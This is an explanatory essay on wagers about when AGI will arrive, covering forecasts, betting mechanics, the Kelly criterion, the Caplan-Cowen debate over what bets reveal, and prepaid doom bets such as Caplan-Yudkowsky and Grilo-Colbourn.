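# Betting on AI timelines: what wagers on the arrival of AGI reveal about belief, and whether they improve it

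## What is a bet on AI timelines?

A bet on AI timelines is a wager about when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. Usually two people who disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI) settle on a date, most often less than ten years away. One pays if AGI has arrived by then, and the other pays if it hasn't. Supporters of such bets think they show what people really believe, rather than what they like to say, and that the prospect of losing makes people think harder. Critics doubt both claims. Judging the dispute requires knowing what the bettors are predicting and how their stakes imply a probability.

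### AGI and timelines

AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans do. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, use the term for systems that match or beat humans at most paid work across many fields, and add that AGI is a family of related concepts. Opinions on how far off it is vary widely. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that some commentators deny AGI is possible, while Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some current models already amount to a kind of AGI.

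Part of the reason is commercial. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a working definition that fits their own plans. But the paper argues that company interest is not the only cause. When researchers announced in 2023 that they had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as a sign of AGI. More evidence about the model could not have settled the argument. Similarly, two people who bet on "AGI" without defining it could look at the same system and both claim the winnings.

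Forecasts also depend heavily on the choice of definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. The median date for "full automation of labor", which sounds nearly synonymous, was 2116, 69 years later.

A person's AI timeline is the set of probabilities they give to AGI arriving by various dates, for example 10% by 2028, 30% by 2032, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2100, with the last 20% left for later or never. People often state only the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, so someone who says "my timeline is 2040" may still see a substantial chance of AGI by 2030. A timeline also has to specify the event. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may be counting down to, from the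 first system with particular capabilities to the death of every human.

### How far apart forecasters are

Three forecasts from 2026 give an idea of the range.

The latest dates come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. Panelists forecast the arrival of a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in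 forecasting tournaments, said 2047.

News reports tend to quote the 2050 and drop the "if". Multiplying through by the 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the unconditional median falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, since medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions and scores them, gave much earlier dates. About 1,900 of them had a median of November 2030 for the "first general AI system", with the middle half of the probability running from March 2028 to October 2036. But they were predicting a different event. Under the rules, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. It must also assemble a complicated model car and reach set scores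 on two benchmarks, one of question-answering and one of programming. The rules don't require the system to run a law practice well or to be cheap.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance at under 4% that by November AI would have sped up progress as much as they now thought it had. The main reason they changed their minds was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

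Others read the METR report and changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz thought it somewhat less likely than not that an AI able to take over AI research would arrive in 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that the report covered only the automation of AI research. Going from that to AI that beats experts at virtually all cognitive work may depend on collecting data in other fields, and people with long timelines have always said that collecting this data is the slow part.

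The record so far favors the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public were the least accurate, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier but not to discard them, because 18 months of progress tests a forecast about 2050 only indirectly.

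### The parts of a bet

People who bet on an AI timeline put money on one date from it. They have to agree on a claim (for instance, that a system meeting the Metaculus rules will exist) and a deadline, which forecasters also call the horizon. They also have to settle the odds, the stakes, who will judge the outcome, and how and when the loser pays.

A bet needs a judge as well as a claim, because any wording leaves room for argument. On Metaculus, if no demonstration or credible statement from a developer settles the question first, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide it by majority vote. Payment also works differently for the two sides. Someone who bets on AGI by the end of 2035 can collect as soon as it arrives, perhaps in 2029. The doubter has to wait for the deadline, then find the other person and hope they still have the money.

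Odds and stakes are easy to confuse. The stakes are the amounts each side can lose, and the odds are the ratio between them. Only the odds determine how probable the event must be before a bet is worth taking. Suppose a bettor stakes $1 to win $b, and assigns probability p to winning. With probability p the bettor gains b, and with probability 1 − p loses 1, so the expected gain is

p × b − (1 − p) × 1 = p(1 + b) − 1.

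The expected profit is zero when p = 1/(1 + b), the break-even probability. For someone who stakes $1 to win $3, this is 1/4, so the bet has a positive expected profit for anyone who thinks the event is more than 25% likely. Multiplying both stakes by a thousand doesn't change the break-even probability.

Suppose two people bet at those odds on whether the Metaculus event will happen by the end of 2030. A forecaster who agrees with the Metaculus median thinks it about 50% likely and, by betting that it will happen, expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1 for every dollar staked. A skeptic who thinks it 10% likely should take the other side, putting up $3 to win $1, and expects to gain 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $3 = $0.60. They can agree to bet because both expect to profit, as they would at any odds with a break-even probability between 10% and 50%. At 30%, halfway between their estimates, their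 expected gains are equal.

Someone who accepts the believer's side at 3 to 1 is acting as if their probability is above 25%. Their actual probability may be lower, since people also bet to hedge or to show off.

### Three ways to bet

The simplest bet on AI timelines is a private agreement between two people or small groups who write their own terms. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of an August 2026 bet on US economic growth. One side staked $60,000 against the other's $240,000, so its break-even probability was 20%. Such a bet can be about anything the two sides can put into words, but each has to trust the other to pay.

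In a prediction market, people bet against a crowd instead of a known opponent. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Buying a contract at 25 cents is the same bet as before, risking 25 cents to win 75, with the same break-even probability of 25%. The price moves as people trade, and a trader can usually sell before the deadline if there is a buyer. Some markets use real money, while others, such as Manifold, use play money. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question has shown an expected arrival year of 2036, compared with 2030 on Metaculus. These dates aren't directly comparable because 2036 is an average and 2030 is a median, and a modest chance of AGI in 2080 or 2100 makes the average much later while barely changing the median.

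In the third form, which Metaculus uses, forecasters stake only their reputations. They state a probability, and a formula called a scoring rule awards points once the outcome is known. The rule has to be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A common example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 25% and says 25% expects a penalty of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. Saying either 50% or zero raises the expected penalty to 0.25. Forecasters therefore have a reason to state their exact probability, whereas taking a side in a bet at fixed odds shows only whether their probability is above or below the one implied by the odds.

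### A tax on bullshit

Supporters of betting take their slogan from the economist Alex Tabarrok's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012), which was about election forecasting rather than AI. Nate Silver, whose statistical model gave Barack Obama a high chance of re-election, had offered a bet to one of his critics, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which ran Silver's blog, disapproved. Tabarrok took the opposite view. He argued that betting costs people who talk without caring about the truth more than it costs people who know something, because they lose more often. Willingness to bet is therefore, in his view, a signal of honest belief, and the losses are a tax that bullshitters pay to those "with genuine knowledge".

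Tabarrok answered the worry that a bet on Obama would give Silver a stake in Obama's victory by pointing out that Silver didn't need to bet on Obama. The model implied odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, or a probability of 75 to 80%, so if Silver believed it, he should have been willing to take either side of a modest bet at those odds. Tabarrok proposed that the *Times* bet part of Silver's salary, choose the side at random, and not tell him which side he had until after the election. This would give Silver a strong incentive to forecast accurately without giving him a reason to prefer either candidate.

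Suppose a pundit announces an 80% chance that AGI will arrive by a given date but privately believes the chance is 60%. If the pundit bets on arrival at the announced odds, they risk $4 to win $1 and expect to lose $1 (0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $4). If they bet against it, they risk $1 to win $4 and expect to gain $1. When a coin toss decides which side they take, the exaggeration loses them nothing on average, though their gains and losses swing more widely than an honest forecaster's would. They do expect to lose money when an opponent chooses the side, because a critic who also believes the chance is 60% will bet against arrival and leave the pundit to bet on it. An open offer to bet either way at one's stated odds is therefore a much stronger signal of sincerity than a bet on a side picked by chance.

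The phrase "tax on bullshit" combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that bets reveal beliefs, because others can infer what people think from the bets they accept or turn down. The second is that having to bet makes people's beliefs more accurate. A bet could reveal a sincere but hopelessly wrong opinion without improving it. Tabarrok discussed both claims in a later Marginal Revolution post, *Bets and Beliefs*. He wrote that bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily", and argued that a tax on bullshit reduces the supply because people who may have to pay are more careful and precise. He also quoted the economist Adam Ozimek, who thought that much of the benefit comes from settling the terms, since this forces a vague writer to make a specific claim. If Ozimek is right, even a bet that falls through during negotiation does some good.

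Tabarrok's co-blogger Tyler Cowen disliked the idea of a duty to bet and feared that it would become "a tax upon ideas". Bryan Caplan, another economist and a keen bettor, replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* (Bet On It) that it would tax false ideas. He then conceded that it would also tax thinking out loud, and narrowed the target to people who think out loud and refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. This is a fair defense of using bets to end arguments that have gone on too long, but a weaker defense of demanding a bet from anyone who offers a guess.

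A bet on AI timelines can also take much longer to settle. Silver's critic would have known within days who owed whom. Someone who bets in 2026 that AGI will arrive by 2035 can enjoy nine years of attention for the prediction before having to pay if they lose.

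## What does accepting a bet show about a person's beliefs?

In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that one can measure how strongly a person believes a claim by offering them bets on it and finding the lowest odds they will accept. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and equated a person's credence, the probability they assign to a claim, with the odds at which they would bet on it. Both men knew that the method fails under some conditions, and bets on AGI often meet those conditions.

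### Credence as a price

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 and nothing if it doesn't. By de Finetti's definition, a person has a 30% credence that AGI will arrive by then if they consider 30 cents a fair price both to buy and to sell the ticket. The definition includes selling because someone willing to buy at 30 cents may think the ticket is worth 90.

These prices should follow the rules of probability, and the usual reason is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. According to the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, if someone's prices break those rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side.

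Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, a 20% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2040, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The first two numbers should add up to the third, but they total only 40%. An opponent can charge the forecaster 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2040, and buy $1 tickets on the two shorter periods from them for 20 cents each. The forecaster is now 10 cents down and can't win it back. If AGI arrives by 2040, they collect $1 on one ticket and pay out $1 on another. If it doesn't, none of the tickets pays. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no set of bets can guarantee a loss for a forecaster whose prices obey the rules of probability.

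The Dutch book argument tests only whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving this century and one who gives it a 99% chance of arriving by next year can both avoid a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

It also doesn't show that real people trade at prices equal to their credences. They can refuse to bet. The value of a dollar may depend on how much money they have, as in the encyclopedia's example of a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. That person might risk $2 on either of two bets but not $4 on both. Buying a ticket also differs from selling one, since the seller gets cash now and may have to pay years later.

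Inferring a person's credence from a bet requires assuming that every dollar is worth the same to them, however many they have and whichever way the bet turns out. That assumption is hard to defend for bets on AGI, which might make money nearly worthless. The inference also requires assuming that the bettor wants only money from the bet and doesn't suspect that the opponent knows more. De Finetti conceded in his later work that such suspicion is a problem, and Ramsey had already noticed that merely proposing a bet can change a person's opinion.

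De Finetti hoped to avoid trouble with the value of money by keeping the stakes small. But Ramsey pointed out that people have a "reluctance to bother with trifles", so a stake can also be too small to measure belief.

### What one accepted bet shows

People who bet on AI usually take one side of a single bet, at odds they have negotiated. They rarely state the odds at which they would take either side, so the bet only puts a bound on their credence, and that bound can be very loose.

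The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet of this kind in December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks, mostly intellectual and creative, and agreed that a panel of judges would decide how many AI could do by the end of 2027. If AI can do eight or more, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

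Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is 20,000/22,000, or 90.9%. If he cared only about the money, he must have thought AI had a better than 90.9% chance of completing eight tasks. Marcus only needed to think the chance was lower than that, so he could have put it at 2% or 85% and still liked the bet. The announcement warns readers "not to infer Gary's beliefs from the odds" and attributes the odds to Brundage's strong confidence.

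Marcus's other statements are more informative. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. This puts him well below the 90.9% ceiling, although it isn't a probability for 2027.

Brundage's side of the bet is also odd. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance in January 2025, though AI has advanced a great deal since. Anyone who agreed with them should have been willing to put up almost $5 against each $1 of his. Instead, he put up $10 against each $1 of Marcus's. A bettor who wanted money would at least have asked for better terms, so it seems likely that Brundage was paying to show how confident he was, which is a private motive the theory has to rule out.

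Both men also pledged to donate the same amounts whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000, but to a charity he picks himself. The result therefore decides who directs the whole $22,000, but it can't make either man richer or poorer.

How much incentive remains depends on how much they care about that. Suppose both would have given these sums to their own favorite charities anyway, and Brundage thinks a dollar does half as much good at Marcus's charity as at his. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $10,000, and winning gains him $1,000. The break-even probability is still 90.9%, but the effective stakes are halved, and they fall to zero if he likes the two charities equally. If he wouldn't otherwise have donated at all, he is $20,000 poorer whether he wins or loses, and agreeing to the bet was mainly a decision to give money away.

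Brundage's reputation is still at stake, and probably matters more than the choice of charity. But the gains and losses in reputation don't follow the 10 to 1 odds. If the public remembers only who won, and Brundage would gain as much standing from winning as he would lose from losing, the bet is worthwhile for him whenever he thinks his chance of winning is above 50%. He might also earn some admiration for offering long odds. The 90.9% bound is therefore weaker than it looks, and the best evidence of Brundage's confidence may be his public statement that he was confident.

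### What the size of the stake adds

Odds give a bound, and the amount someone stakes might narrow it, since a person who is surer of winning should be willing to risk more. The Kelly criterion, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, makes the connection exact. It gives the fraction of their wealth that a bettor should stake to make it grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. For someone with credence p who can win $b for every $1 staked, the fraction is

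f = p − (1 − p)/b.

A win multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets these factors multiply together, so the bettor should maximize the average logarithm of wealth, p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f). Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the formula.

In the August 2026 bet on economic growth, the odds on the smaller stake were b = 4. At the break-even probability of 20%, the formula gives a stake of zero. At a credence of 30% it gives 12.5% of wealth, and at 50% it gives 0.5 − 0.5/4 = 0.375, or 37.5%.

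Under Kelly's rule, a person with $200,000 and a credence of 50% should stake $75,000 at these odds, but few people bet anything like that much. If this person stakes $300, an observer who solves the formula for credence, p = (1 + bf)/(1 + b), will infer only 20.1%. The calculation shows that people who make friendly $300 bets on AGI aren't choosing their stakes by Kelly's rule, not that they are all almost indifferent to the bet.

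People have reasons to stake less than the Kelly formula recommends. The formula assumes that the bettor can keep making similar bets, but a bet on AGI by 2035 happens once. Much of a person's wealth may be tied up in a house or a pension. People also doubt their own probabilities, and someone who stakes 37.5% of their wealth on a credence of 50% will regret it if a better-informed estimate would have been 15%. Cautious gamblers stake only a fraction of the recommended amount.

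In a private bet, the stake also depends on how much the other side will risk. If Marcus was 90% sure of winning at 10 to 1, the formula would put his stake at 89% of his wealth. But every dollar he added would have required ten more from Brundage, so his $2,000 stake may reflect only what Brundage was prepared to lose.

A bet of a few hundred dollars shows, at most, whether someone's credence is above or below the break-even probability, and it may not show even that. Suppose someone stakes $300 at 4 to 1 on AGI arriving by a given date. They break even at 20%, but their credence is 15%, so they expect to lose 0.85 × $300 − 0.15 × $1,200 = $75. Some people would pay that for a reputation as an early believer in AGI, or for the fun of having something to root for.

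### Why people turn down good bets

Accepting a bet gives only a bound on a person's credence, and refusing it does not necessarily give the opposite bound. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten assumed that it does, telling someone who had put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 25% that anyone who really thought so should be willing to lose $1,000 or gain $3,000. But 25% is the break-even probability at those odds, so someone at exactly 25% has no reason to take the bet. People with higher credences may also have good reasons to refuse.

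A person may refuse a bet they think is favorable because they are risk-averse. At 4 to 1, a bettor with a credence of 50% expects to gain $1.50 for every dollar staked. But if they care about the logarithm of their wealth, as Kelly's rule assumes, they should refuse to stake more than 75% of it. At that stake, a win would quadruple their wealth and a loss would cut it to a quarter, and these changes cancel out on a logarithmic scale. Many people are more cautious than that, and someone with children or a mortgage may sensibly refuse a much smaller stake.

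Another is adverse selection, the risk that the people most eager to bet against you know something you don't. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, models this risk. Two people start with different probabilities for an event, and each then privately receives a clue, a number that tends to be higher if the event is going to happen. An outsider names the odds, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept. Each person knows that the other will accept only after seeing a clue that favors the other's side, so each treats the other's acceptance as evidence against their own side and becomes warier of betting.

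In one example, Morris found that two people never bet unless one person's initial odds are more than four times the other's. Odds here are the probability that the event will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so 50% is odds of 1 and 25% is odds of 1/3. On the simple theory, people with those two credences should both be happy to bet at any break-even probability between 25% and 50%, but in Morris's example they never do. A believer at 50% and a skeptic at 10% have odds of 1 and 1/9, which differ enough for them to bet sometimes. But putting a break-even probability of 30% into his formulas gives a bet only 17 to 20% of the time, depending on whether the event is going to happen. The factor of four comes from the clues he assumed, and other assumptions would change it.

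Bettors on AGI have good reason to worry that their opponent knows more than they do. Employees of AI companies see models that the public hasn't seen, so an outsider who gets a confident challenge from one of them should wonder what prompted it. An outsider who refuses may be sensibly wary of what the opponent knows, so the refusal is weak evidence of when the outsider expects AGI to arrive.

Bets also take time and money to arrange. Suppose a skeptic has to keep $3,000 in escrow for nine years, without interest, to win $1,000. The money would earn about $1,270 elsewhere at 4% a year, so even a skeptic who is certain of winning should refuse. In the comments on Caplan's *I Win My Long-Term Unemployment Bet with Tyler* (2016), one reader wrote that he wouldn't bet with Caplan even on a sure thing, because he would have to let Caplan hold his money for years. Without escrow, the winner has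 to trust the loser to pay, and in many places courts won't enforce a private wager.

People may also decline a bet because they can get better odds elsewhere. A commenter on the economics website Econlib (2013) gave the example of someone who expected Mitt Romney to win the 2012 US presidential election. This person should have declined an even-money bet, because the prediction market Intrade offered better odds on Romney. Others don't care enough about small sums to bother betting. One Econlib writer, who thought Caplan was on the right side of almost all his bets, gave this as a reason for not betting at all.

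### Caplan against Cowen

Caplan rejects such excuses for not betting. He wrote on Econlib (2016) that he used to think people who bet were fools, but now thinks people who don't bet are "knaves". In *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option* (Bet On It), he argued that people who refuse to make any bets at all show that, deep down, they know they don't know what they're talking about.

Whether Caplan is right depends on how often sincere people refuse bets. Suppose, for illustration, that sincere forecasters turn down 80% of bets and bluffers turn down 95%. An observer starts out thinking a forecaster is equally likely to be sincere or bluffing. If the forecaster refuses a bet, the observer should raise the chance of bluffing only to 54%. If the forecaster accepts, the observer should raise the chance of sincerity to 80%. Acceptance is therefore much stronger evidence than refusal when nearly everyone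 refuses. Caplan's argument works better against a pundit who makes bold predictions for years and refuses bets of any size at any odds, because fewer innocent explanations fit all of those refusals.

In *Betting your views, follow-up* (Marginal Revolution, 2009), Cowen observed that nobody bets on more than a small share of their opinions, so never betting is just one end of a normal range. He thought a reputation for seeking the truth was a better sign of commitment than money, and that few of the scientists who had done the most good were public bettors. The point about scientists doesn't prove much, because public betting is rare in any group and we would expect few great scientists to do it even if it were useful.

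Cowen and Caplan did bet with each other around the start of 2014. Cowen agreed to pay Caplan $10 if US unemployment fell below 5% before September 2033, and Caplan agreed to pay Cowen $1 if it didn't. The odds were the same as Brundage's, so Cowen needed to be at least 90.9% sure that unemployment wouldn't fall that low. He needed to be even surer because he would have to pay as soon as he lost but couldn't collect until 2033. If he expected any loss to come after about two years, and discounted future money at 3% a year, his break-even probability was about 94%. Unemployment fell to 4.9% in January 2016, and Caplan wrote that Cowen's "extreme confidence" had been badly misplaced.

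One of Caplan's readers replied that an extremely confident person would have bet more than $10. Years earlier, Cowen had also written that he bet with Caplan "mostly for fun". We can't tell from the bet alone which reading is right, because the odds support Caplan's and the stake supports his reader's.

After losing, Cowen objected that bets lock people into positions and make the outcome about the bettors' relative status. He had been arguing against a duty to bet since at least 2009, though some readers thought he was objecting because he had lost. Caplan answered on Econlib that people who lose a bet should lose some standing, because their theory's prediction failed. He added that gloating winners are a smaller problem than pundits who celebrate constantly because they never say what would count as being wrong.

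This is a reasonable defense of betting, but it supports Cowen on the narrower question of what bets show about belief. If bettors mainly win and lose status, an observer can't calculate their break-even probability from the dollar odds.

Caplan accepts that a single win may be luck. In *What a Bet Shows* (Bet On It), he put more weight on a long record, such as his own, which was then 14 wins in 14 bets. If each bet had been a coin toss, he would have had one chance in 16,384 of winning them all. If he had picked bets that he was 90% likely to win, the chance would have been 23%. The record therefore can't show how much better his judgment was without an estimate of how lopsided the bets were. It also doesn't show how confident he was in any one bet.

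Cowen proposes looking instead at people's investments, which are usually far larger than their bets. The economist Noah Smith explained the theory behind this: the risk of any asset, including a bet, depends on everything else its owner holds. He then demonstrated it by making bets with two people and arranging them so that he couldn't lose. Suppose he had staked $100 to win $300 on AGI by 2030 against a skeptic, and $200 to win $200 on the other side against a believer. He would gain $300 and lose $200 if AGI arrived, and lose $100 and gain $200 if it didn't. He would make $100 either way, so he could accept both bets whatever his credence, even though they might seem to put it between 25% and 50%.

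Few bets on AI are so easy to hedge, because hardly anyone else offers the same terms. Tabarrok made this point on Marginal Revolution, and added that investments can't reveal most beliefs because there are far fewer assets than possible futures. For example, no share pays out only if AGI arrives by 2035. Caplan argued in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* (Bet On It) that if investments revealed beliefs, Cowen and Smith should be able to infer a stranger's opinions from the stranger's portfolio, and they can't. He also pointed out that most people rarely adjust their investments, even when they change their minds. A true belief may also give no reason to trade, because prices may already reflect it. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 has no reason to buy shares in an AI company if the price already reflects that date.

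Caplan's theory of "rational irrationality" holds that people think more carefully when they stand to lose more from their own mistakes. Cowen replied to Caplan that, if so, a trivial bet should be poor evidence of what someone really thinks, and he compared such bets to cheering for a sports team. Caplan could answer that most public predictions carry no financial penalty for being wrong, so even a $10 bet is an improvement. But his theory does suggest giving a $10 bet much less weight than a $10,000 one.

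Caplan has the better argument when the question is specific and has a date. A bet on whether AGI will arrive by 2035 at least concerns that question directly, whereas a retirement account reflects guesses about inflation, taxes and how long its owner will live.

Cowen's case is stronger when he counts more than financial assets. He wrote that people show what they really think by whom they marry, how much they spend and how they use their time. Dourado's *Some points on betting* says everyone in the dispute accepted Cowen's point that a big part of anyone's portfolio is in assets that aren't traded. Brundage worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness, and those years were surely worth more to him than $20,000. They are good evidence that he took the prospect of AGI seriously but poor evidence of when he expected it, because a person who thinks AGI would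 transform the world might be as willing to spend a career preparing for it at a credence of 10% as at 90%.

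## Why bet on AGI if money may be worthless afterwards?

Treating every dollar as equally valuable does little harm in most bets, because an election result or an unemployment figure barely changes what $100 can do for someone. But someone who wins a bet that AGI will arrive gets paid only after it has arrived, and by then they may be dead or so rich that another $100 makes no difference.

### The break-even probability when dollars differ

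Let v be the value to the bettor of a dollar after AGI, compared with a dollar in a world where AGI hasn't arrived. For someone with credence p who stakes $1 to win $b on AGI, each dollar won now counts as only v dollars, so the expected gain becomes

p × bv − (1 − p) = p(1 + bv) − 1,

so the bet is worth taking only if

p > 1/(1 + bv).

When v is 1, this is the usual break-even probability, which is 20% at odds of 4 to 1. At the same odds, the bettor needs a credence above 50% when v is 0.25 and above 96% when v is 0.01. When v is 0, no odds are long enough, because the winnings are worth nothing.

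*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the written terms of the August 2026 growth bet, gives odds of 4 to 1 and an "implied probability" of 20%, which is correct only if v is 1. The side betting on growth wins if US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, as logarithmic utility implies, a 15% rise in income makes v about 0.87 and raises the threshold only slightly, to 22%. The winners would collect as soon as the official figures showed the jump. If the bet paid out only after incomes had quadrupled, v would be 0.25 and the threshold 50%.

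The condition can also be written as

v × p/(1 − p) > 1/b.

The left side is the bettor's odds on AGI multiplied by v, and an accepted bet bounds only this product. A person with a credence of 50% and a v of 0.25 will accept and refuse the same bets as a person with a credence of 20% and a v of 1, so an observer who sees only their bets can't tell them apart.

Disagreement about v can also prevent a bet that both sides would otherwise want. Suppose a believer puts the probability of AGI at 30% and a skeptic puts it at 10%. If both count every dollar equally, they can agree on any odds between about 2.3 to 1 and 9 to 1. If the believer has a v of 0.25, they need more than 9.3 to 1. The skeptic, who doesn't expect AGI to change the value of money, still won't go above 9 to 1, so they can't agree on a bet even though the believer thinks AGI is three times as likely as the skeptic does.

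### What could happen to the value of a dollar

If AGI causes extinction, v is zero. For someone who thinks AGI has a 90% chance of killing everybody and would otherwise leave the value of money unchanged, v averages 0.1, and a bet on AGI at 4 to 1 is worth making only if they are more than 71% sure of winning.

Money can lose its value to a person well before that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *How can I bet on short timelines* that money was useful to him only before the "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome. He gave a 50% chance that this point would come by 2030. A commenter asked whether he would still want to spend money on himself and his family if the decline afterwards were slow. Kokotajlo replied that he would probably get by, and that if he didn't, it wouldn't matter much. A person who wants money mainly to prevent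 a disaster can therefore have a v near zero even while money still buys things.

Abundance could also make the winnings worthless. If AGI makes nearly everything cheap, the winner of $4,000 may already have the things that $4,000 used to buy.

But v could also be greater than 1. AGI that does most human work might push wages down and leave people dependent on what they own. Someone who had lost a salary would then need an extra dollar more than before. If v is 2, the threshold at odds of 4 to 1 falls to 11%. An observer who assumed that v was 1 would then overestimate the bettor's credence, rather than underestimate it as in the cases of extinction and abundance.

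A bettor who isn't sure what AGI will bring has to average over these outcomes, which can raise or lower the chance of winning he needs to accept a bet. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which the two effects nearly cancel. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if by the end of 2044 the world's yearly output has been at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Counting only dollars, Karnofsky breaks even with a 16.7% chance of winning. If we ignore ordinary growth and assume that his income follows the world's, his v is 0.25 after a quadrupling and 2 after a halving. He would need a 44% chance if he could win only through a quadrupling, and 9% if only through a halving. If he thinks the two equally likely, v averages 1.125 and he needs 15%, close to the dollar figure. Whether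 to take the bet therefore depends on what someone thinks AI will do to the economy as well as whether they think it will do anything: at these odds, someone who expected only the boom should have refused at a credence of 40%, while someone who expected only the collapse should have accepted at 10%.

### Paying the believer first

A prepaid bet avoids the problem of paying the winner too late. The person who doubts that the catastrophe will happen pays the believer at once, and the believer repays the money with a premium if the deadline passes safely.

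The best-known example is a bet between Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone. In January 2017, as Caplan reported on Econlib, he paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that no human controls has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world has ended only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface. Caplan was willing to bet on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

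To see what such a bet implies, write X for the payment now, R for the repayment, T for the number of years between them and q for the believer's credence in the catastrophe. If the believer discounts future money at a rate r, the bet is better than doing nothing when X is greater than (1 − q)R/(1 + r)^T, or

q > 1 − X(1 + r)^T/R.

In this bet R is twice X and T is 13 years. A believer who doesn't discount future money needs a credence of 50% to break even. With a discount rate of 3% a year above inflation, the threshold falls to 27%. At 5.5% it falls to zero, because $100 invested at that rate doubles in 13 years. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

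Yudkowsky also warned readers not to draw conclusions from his bet with Caplan, the most famous one on AI doom. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had won everything he bet on. Yudkowsky explained that he asked for the bet so that Caplan's winning streak would favor the world's survival, and so it did not "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky hoped to lose. The bet was therefore partly a joke, and it is a poor guide to what Yudkowsky believed in 2017.

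### €10,000 against the end of the world

Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn made a more serious prepaid bet in 2024. Grilo had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mostly supports AI safety work, but he had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. Colbourn, an investor, thought AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom if it came. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

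Under the bet described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns for a halt to AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organization he chooses, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024. Grilo's current choice is The Humane League, an animal charity. Winning would double Grilo's €10,000 in real terms over 3.67 years, a return of about 21% a year.

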